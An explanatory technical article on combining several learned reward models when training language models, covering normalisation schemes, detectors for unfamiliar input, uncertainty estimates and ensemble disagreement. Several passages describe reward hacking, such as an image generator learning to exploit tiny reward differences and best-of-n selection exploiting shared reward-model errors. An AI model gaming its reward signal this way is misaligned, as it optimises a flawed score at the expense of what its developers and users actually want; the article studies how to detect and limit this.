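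Olaleye and colleagues tried whitening, which removes the correlation between rewards so that whatever two rewards have in common isn't counted twice. However, they prove that this can give a reward a negative effective weight. With assigned weights of 1 and 0.3, the second reward's effective weight becomes negative once the correlation exceeds 0.55. In a mathematics experiment with these weights, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 while accuracy rose, because training discouraged the requested format. They advise developers to merge near-duplicate rewards, such as two reward models trained on similar data, or leave them unwhitened. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) also uses whitening, on a mixture that includes scores from a learned reward model.

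Stage-aware weighting (*SAW*) changes the reward weights as training progresses. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) argue that once a policy has mastered one reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise. They weight each reward in proportion to its coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean across the batch.

One of their examples shows why they distrust normalising each reward separately. Among four responses, the first is clearly best on a reward the model has not yet mastered, so it gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. On a reward the model has mastered, normalisation turns noise of ±0.05 into advantages of ±1.41. If the noise lowers the first response's score and raises the second's, their combined advantages are 0.32 and 0.83, so the second response wrongly ranks higher.

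With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, SAW raised tool-calling accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% when added to GRPO, and from 33.8% to 34.0% when added to GDPO. On a summarisation task scored by a language model, it raised the total score from 18.20 to 18.80 out of 20 with GRPO, and from 18.80 to 19.07 with GDPO. These gains are small, but SAW added less than 3% to the time per training step.

### Small differences that become large

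Learned reward models give continuous scores, so two responses can differ by a very small amount. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) found that in image generation, reward models often gave similar images nearly identical scores, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation turned trivial differences into large advantages. The image generator then learned to exploit those differences. For GRPO with a single reward, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that halving the reward's standard deviation, with nothing else changed, quadruples the lower bound on the mean squared error of the estimated update.

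Adding the rewards first doesn't always prevent this. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), a paper on training language model agents, shows that a small extra reward can control the advantage when every attempt in a group fails the main task. If four answers are all wrong and one earns a brevity reward with a weight of 0.1, the totals are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0, and the advantages are 1.5, −0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. A weight of 1 would give the same advantages. Li and colleagues give this as a reason a low weight on an easy reward may not protect a harder one.

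The following example is invented, and its numbers come from none of these papers. It shows the effect of normalising each reward separately when one reward model gives every response nearly the same score. Four responses are about equally safe but differ greatly in helpfulness.

| Response | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Advantage, scores added first | Safety advantage | Helpfulness advantage | Sum of the two advantages |
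|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.01 | 1 | −1.22 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 0 |
| B | 2.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1.99 | 7 | 1.22 | −1.22 | 1.22 | 0 |
| D | 2.00 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, the separately normalised advantages cancel exactly, so the policy learns nothing about which response is better. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the safety scores imply that 50.5% of people would prefer A to C on safety, and the helpfulness scores imply that 99.8% would prefer C to A on helpfulness. Separate normalisation treats these preferences as equally strong, so noise in the safety scores could cancel a real preference for C on helpfulness.

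The opposite error is also possible. If the safety scores are 2.00, 2.00, 2.00 and 1.99, the last response gets a safety advantage of −1.5. It would get the same advantage if its score were −3.00, even though a response scoring −3.00 might be dangerous and one scoring 1.99 almost certainly isn't.

For the prompt in the table, CorrGRPO keeps the preference for C. But the safety and helpfulness scores are perfectly negatively correlated, so their correlations sum to zero and only ε remains in the denominator. The formula then gives very large advantages, and this prompt can dominate the batch.

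SAW solves the problem if these four responses make up the batch and their scores are used unchanged. It gives safety less than 1% of the weight, because its coefficient of variation is 0.004, compared with 0.61 for helpfulness. However, a reward model's prompt offset is arbitrary, and changing it changes the coefficient. He and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest subtracting the lowest score in the batch when a learned reward model has no known minimum. Here, that gives safety scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0 and 0.01 and helpfulness scores of 0, 3, 6 and 3. The two coefficients are then equal, apart from the effect of any small constant added for numerical stability, and the cancellation returns.

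### How much of the evidence uses learned reward models

Most of the experiments on these four methods used rewards that a program could calculate.

| Method | Rewards in the experiments |
|---|---|
| MO-GRPO | Simulated rewards; a learned translation score with a readability score; a learned reward model with a length rule |
| GDPO | Rules and program checks in all three tasks |
| CorrGRPO | Rules and program checks in all three tasks |
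| SAW | Rules for tool calling; a language model's ratings for summaries |

None of these experiments combined reward models trained on different annotator pools. The closest additional evidence is from image captioning, where *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) applied GDPO's normalisation to continuous rewards for correctness, coverage and writing quality, calculated from the judgments of language and vision models. The paper reports better results than with GRPO. The full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score for correctness and completeness from 46.0 to 53.4, but that gain also reflects the choice of rewards and a rule about length.

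### Equal spread and equal importance

Giving every reward the same spread prevents one reward model from dominating just because its scores are larger. This is useful with off-the-shelf reward models, whose scales can be very different. But developers can equalise the spreads without recalculating them for every prompt.

Ichihara and colleagues tried estimating each reward's mean and standard deviation once, on older translation data, and keeping them fixed during training. This also prevented the policy from sacrificing translation quality for readability, with results only slightly worse than MO-GRPO's. They conclude that a reasonable scale matters more than normalising each group. However, the estimates can be wrong for new data, since translation datasets from different years had different statistics.

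A fixed scale also keeps small differences small. Suppose both reward models in the invented example have a standard deviation of 2 across a large set of prompts. After dividing by 2, A leads C by 0.01 on safety and C leads A by 3 on helpfulness, so the policy learns to prefer C. A safety score five points below the others would still count heavily, because the gap would be 2.5 after dividing.

Giving both reward models' scores the same spread in effect weights them equally, and nothing in the scores shows that equal weights are right. Ichihara and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights can be a problem when one reward concerns safety and another style, or when one reward model is less reliable than another. A developer who wants safety to count three times as much still has to set that weight and check on real prompts that it changes the policy's behaviour as intended.

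## Detecting that a reward model is scoring unfamiliar input

A fixed weight treats a reward model as equally reliable on every prompt. In the example of the feverish toddler, the developer would like to give the safety model less weight because that model was trained on requests for poisons and weapons. But its score of −1.0 for the correct dose doesn't show that the prompt is unfamiliar. The developer needs a detector, a second number that rises when the score is less reliable.

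### Unusual input, uncertain scores and wrong scores

A detector can check whether an input is unusual, whether a score is uncertain, or whether a score is wrong. An input is unusual if it differs from the training data. A score is uncertain if another model that fits the training data equally well could give a different score. A score is wrong if it mispredicts what the annotators would choose.

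A reward model can still score unfamiliar input accurately. The one that Clymer and colleagues trained on Python problems was right about American history 84% of the time. A wrong score can also look certain because every member of an ensemble makes the same mistake. In experiments by Eisenstein and colleagues, all the members of an ensemble overrated lists.

A near-tie between two scores isn't a reliable warning either. It may mean that people are evenly split, or that the reward model has too little data to predict which response they prefer. Researchers call uncertainty from a lack of data "epistemic," and most detectors are designed to isolate it because more comparisons can reduce it.

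### Distance from the training data

Bai and colleagues built a detector for unusual prompts in 2022. They wanted to know whether an assistant could reject strange or harmful requests after seeing only ordinary ones. The detector works as follows:

1. Run the helpfulness prompts through a language model and record the activations at one layer as a vector v for each prompt.
2. Calculate the average vector μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each activation varies and which ones vary together.
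3. For a new prompt, calculate the Mahalanobis distance, (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ).
4. Subtract the same distance calculated with only the variances, ignoring which activations vary together.

The result is large when the combination of activations is rare in the training data. Suppose two activations each have a mean of 0, a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. A prompt with activations of 2 and 2 fits the correlation and gets −3.8, while one with activations of 2 and −2 goes against it and gets 72, even though each activation is just as far from its mean.

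The usual measure of a detector is its AUROC, the probability that it gives a random unfamiliar input a higher value than a random familiar one. Guessing gives 0.5. Using a 52-billion-parameter model, the detector distinguished harmlessness prompts from helpfulness prompts with an AUROC of about 0.85. At that AUROC, if the values for both kinds of prompt were normally distributed with the same spread, a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of familiar prompts would catch only 43% of unfamiliar ones.

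Showing the detector ten harmful prompts raised the AUROC to 0.94, which would mean catching 71% of harmful prompts under the same assumptions. With ten examples, even a model with 13 million parameters reached 0.86. A developer with several reward models already has such examples, because the prompts that trained one model are often unfamiliar to another. These examples help less with prompts that resemble neither dataset, such as a question about a child's fever.

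This detector uses only the prompt, so it can't detect when the policy starts writing unfamiliar responses. The same calculation also works on the activations for a prompt and response together. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a later version for a classifier that screens inputs to language models. This version measures an input's distance to the safe and the unsafe training examples separately, and flags the input as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a threshold.

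### Detecting unfamiliar input from the scores

A developer who uses someone else's reward model may have neither its activations nor its training data. LeVine and colleagues therefore tried a detector that needs only the scores of two responses. They borrowed the energy score from research on classifiers:

E = −log(exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

A high energy counts as a sign of unfamiliar input. The idea is that training raises a model's outputs, and so lowers the energy, on inputs like those it has seen. A simpler detector based on the model's confidence (the larger of the two preference probabilities) did worse in tests with randomly altered words.

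In tests on summarization data machine-translated into French, Spanish and German, the energy score had an AUROC of 0.63 when only the prompts were translated, 0.73 when only the responses were, and 0.77 when both were. With the threshold set to classify 95% of one kind of input correctly, the detector misclassified 60% to 72% of the other kind.

The energy score also depends on the prompt offset. Scores of 3 and 1 give an energy of −3.13, and subtracting 4 from both scores raises it to 0.87, so an arbitrary constant can make a familiar prompt look unfamiliar. Two bad responses to a familiar prompt can also raise an alarm. The developer most needs an alarm when a policy finds a response that the reward model badly overrates, but the high score lowers the energy and makes an alarm less likely.

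### Reward models that report their own uncertainty

Other detectors change the reward model so that it gives each response a range of plausible scores. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways to do this.

| Method | Source of the range |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of heads | 20 small networks on top of one frozen language model |
| Ensemble of adapters | 8 small sets of added parameters that adjust all the model's layers |
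| Dropout | 20 scores from one implicit reward model, each with different features randomly switched off |
| Bayesian final layer | A formula for how well the data determines the final layer's weights |

The first three methods in the table use the standard deviation of the scores as the uncertainty. The Bayesian method calculates it directly. If z is the list of features that the language model computes for a prompt and response, the uncertainty is

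u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

The sum runs over the training comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the two responses differ only by one unit of feature A, and in one other comparison they differ only by one unit of feature B. If we ignore λ, one unit of B adds ten times as much uncertainty as one unit of A.

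This resembles the Mahalanobis distance, but H includes only differences between responses to the same prompt. A feature that depends only on the prompt is the same for both responses, so only λ limits its uncertainty. Part of u can therefore be uncertainty about the prompt offset, which doesn't matter when choosing between responses to one prompt. A developer can remove this part by replacing z with the difference between the two responses' features. The ensembles have a similar problem, because their members can disagree about the offset. *RewardUQ* reduced this disagreement with the same penalty that Eisenstein and colleagues used to pull scores towards zero.

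The team counted a prediction as confident if the ranges for the two responses didn't overlap. They then combined three figures into one ranking score:

S = C_right / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − C_wrong / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

where a is the accuracy, C_right is the share of all comparisons on which the model was confident and right, and C_wrong is the share on which it was confident and wrong. Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 comparisons and confident on 60 of those. If it is also confident on 5 of its 20 mistakes, it scores 0.58. If it is confident on 15 of them, it scores 0.30.

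Calibration was measured both by the usual gap between predicted and actual preference rates and by how far the actual rates fell outside the predicted bounds. A model can score perfectly on the second measure by giving very wide bounds, so that measure means little without the ranking score.

The team trained each method on three preference datasets and tested it on RewardBench. The Bayesian final layer had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of heads when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The language model's size and prior training mattered most. The two methods that keep the language model frozen improved greatly when they started from an existing reward model instead of a general-purpose one. Gains diminished as the models got larger, which the team attributes to overconfidence.

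Most earlier work started from general-purpose models, so a developer could probably improve on it just by starting from a better model. The experiments didn't use the uncertainty estimates to train a policy. They also tested whether confident predictions were right, which doesn't show whether the ranges widen as the input becomes less familiar.

### Disagreement was a weak guide to error

The most common way to detect unfamiliar input is to measure disagreement among reward models. Gleave and Irving (2022) gave an early warning about this method in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned ensembles from a single pretrained model, giving each member a different random final layer and a different resampling of the comparisons.

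They first used disagreement to decide which comparisons of summaries people should label. If disagreement reveals gaps in a model's knowledge, the model should learn more from labels on the comparisons with the most disagreement than from labels on random ones. After 4,096 labels, choosing by disagreement had done no better than choosing at random.

To find out why, they replaced the human annotators with a reward model trained on all the data. This gave them the true preference probabilities, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most 13% of the variation in error. The reward models' probabilities were well calibrated overall, so good average calibration doesn't mean a developer can tell which predictions are wrong.

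Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too alike because they all came from one pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues later found that ensembles work better when their members differ in pretraining, which fits this explanation. Gleave and Irving's 2022 experiments covered only summaries and used models of up to 1.3 billion parameters.

### Errors that every member shares

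In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab explain mathematically why disagreement can miss errors. They write the score from model j, after putting all the models on one scale, as

rⱼ(x, y) = q(x, y) + bⱼ(x) + eⱼ(x, y)

where q is the response's true quality, bⱼ is the prompt offset and eⱼ is the model's error. Suppose each error is the sum of a part c that all J models share and an independent part uⱼ. If the offsets are equal, then

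variance of the average score's error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

expected disagreement = Var(u) · (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here means the variance of the models' scores for one response. The shared part c doesn't affect this variance. The table compares two invented ensembles of four models. Every model has an error variance of 1, but the ensembles differ in how much of that variance is shared.

| Shared variance | Independent variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the average |
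|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.925 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.325 |

The ensemble that disagrees nine times as much has about a third of the other's error variance, so a developer who chose the ensemble with more agreement would pick the worse one.

A developer can't identify an error that all the models share by analyzing their scores alone. If we add any function h(x, y) that averages zero over the responses y to a prompt x to the true quality, and subtract it from every model's error, the scores stay the same. For example, if all the models give lists two extra points, the developer can't tell from the scores whether the models overrate lists or lists really are that much better. Telling the difference requires evidence from outside the ensemble or assumptions about its errors.

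The same analysis shows how little extra models can add. If ρ is the average correlation between the models' errors, J models reduce the error variance as much as

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Five models with a correlation of 0.6 count as about 1.5. Twenty count as 1.6, and no number of them can count as more than 1/ρ, or 1.7.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applies this formula to a panel of nine language models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models were judges that voted for an answer, not reward models. Three of the four tasks tested reasoning about short texts, such as whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority of 100 human labels as the right answer. The fourth was RewardBench.

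| Task | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

On MNLI, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same accuracy would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Choosing one judge from each developer didn't help, and asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated.

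The panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on the MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed. The low number therefore can't be explained only by items that divided the human labelers, where a judge's "error" was sometimes a reasonable minority view. Kohli also tried weighting the judges by accuracy and estimating their individual error patterns. Across the four tasks, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

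### How selection exploits the remaining error

Best-of-n makes shared error more costly because it picks the response with the highest score, which is often one with a large error in its favour. Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this effect. If v is the variance of the average score's error, and large errors are no more common than under a normal distribution with that variance, then

expected overstatement ≤ b̄(x) + √(2v · log n)

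Overstatement is how far the chosen response's score exceeds its true quality, and b̄(x) is the models' average prompt offset. The limit holds because the chosen response's error can't exceed the largest error among the n responses, which grows slowly with n. The quality lost by not choosing the best response is at most 2√(2v · log n) on average, with no b̄(x) term because the offset cancels.

Suppose each model's error variance is 1, the offsets are zero and n is 16. The limit on overstatement is 2.35 points for one model, 1.94 for five models with an error correlation of 0.6, and 1.05 for five independent models. Raising n to 1,024 increases the limit for the five correlated models to 3.07, which is higher than the limit for one model with n = 16.

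The result also holds for a search that adapts to earlier scores, but only if the errors stay within the same limits on each new response. Reinforcement learning can break this condition by moving the policy towards responses that the reward models score less accurately.

To estimate v, a developer has to compare the scores with some outside measure of quality. Any noise in that measure looks like an error that all the reward models share. Using two outside measures with independent errors solves this problem. In a simulation with a true variance of 0.625, a single noisy measure gave an estimate of 1.626 and a pair gave 0.623.

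Suitable pairs of reward models are hard to find. Afrin and Shihab compared two models from different families, neither of which was in the ensemble. Their scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on grade-school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, so at least one of the models was a poor guide to quality on the open-ended prompts.

The audits of real reward models fit the theory but are small. Four models from three families were equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. In a separate test, ensembles of up to five models chose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem. The five-model ensemble chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). None of the five alternatives tested, which included taking the minimum and penalising disagreement, reliably chose better answers than the plain average. Only about 3% of the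 answers were correct, so there was little room for the rules to differ.

They also tried to derive a guarantee for this task from the theory. With data from 80 prompts, the guarantee was too loose to rule anything out, and they estimate that a useful one would need about 100,000 pairs of responses.

### What to do after an alarm

When a detector flags an input as unfamiliar, a developer can lower the weight on one reward model, raise the KL penalty, leave the prompt out of training, or ask for human judgment. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that act on uncertainty. Several subtract a penalty from uncertain rewards during reinforcement learning, and others are language model agents designed to decline to answer or ask clarifying questions when they are uncertain. The survey doesn't compare these approaches experimentally. According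 to Zhang, Cui and colleagues, most benchmarks measure the quality of the uncertainty estimate, not how much acting on it helps.

Lowering every model's weight equally on a prompt amounts to raising the KL penalty there, since halving every score has the same effect as doubling the KL coefficient β. Leaving the prompt out is the limit as the weights approach zero. Lowering only one model's weight instead gives the others more influence.

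The table shows the ideal policy for the toddler's fever under each option, assuming all three responses start out equally likely and β is 1 before any change.

| Action after the alarm | Correct dose | Overdose | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 16% | 74% |
| Ignore the safety model | 37% | 60% | 3% |
| Make the KL penalty four times as large | 26% | 30% | 44% |
| Leave the prompt out | 33% | 33% | 33% |

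Ignoring the safety model is the most dangerous option here because the helpfulness model is also off-distribution. Lowering one model's weight makes sense only if another model is reliable on the same prompt, so each model needs its own detector. The weight should be the same for every response to a prompt. Suppose the safety model's scores for a prompt all include the same offset of 10 points. If a detector cuts that model's weight from 1 to 0.5 for only one of two responses, the offset shifts the gap between their combined scores by 5 points.

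Raising the KL penalty or leaving out the prompt is safer, but neither trains the policy to give the right dose. The dose it gives then depends on the reference policy and on how training on other prompts affects answers about medicine. Leaving out prompts on which the reward models disagree can even make the remaining data worse because, as Afrin and Shihab point out, it can remove cases where averaging would have cancelled the errors and keep those where every model is confidently wrong.

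Of these options, only asking people can put the correct dose first. But human judgments are expensive, and disagreement may not be a good way to choose which prompts to judge. In a pilot by Afrin and Shihab, policies trained on the most disputed prompts scored 0.023 points higher than policies trained on random ones, but with only three training runs per method, the 95% interval ran from −0.023 to 0.069. Part of the budget should go to a random sample that includes prompts that raised no alarm, since errors shared by every model will otherwise stay hidden.

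### False alarms between annotator pools

Reward models trained on different annotator pools can disagree even when each accurately predicts its own annotators' preferences. If 95% of crowdworkers prefer a detailed answer to a question about poisons and 95% of specialists prefer a refusal, two accurate models will disagree sharply even though the input resembles the training data of both.

Treating disagreement between reward models as a sign of unfamiliar input could be harmful. A helpfulness model and a safety model are likely to disagree most on dangerous requests, so a developer who excluded disputed prompts would remove the ones the safety model was built to handle.

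Differences in prompt offset can also cause false alarms, because they raise the variance across the models' scores even when the models agree on every comparison.

A better approach is to check each reward model against its own pool, using measures that don't depend on other pools' models. Two such measures are a prompt's distance from the model's training data and the disagreement among copies trained on the same pool with different seeds. If a prompt is close to both pools' training data and the copies within each pool agree, a large gap between the pools' scores probably reflects different values or instructions. A few new judgments from each pool can confirm this.

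Agreement between pools can be just as misleading. In the toddler's fever example, the two models disagree sharply about whether to refuse but hardly at all about the two doses. A detector based on disagreement would therefore barely flag the comparison between doses, which matters most to the child.
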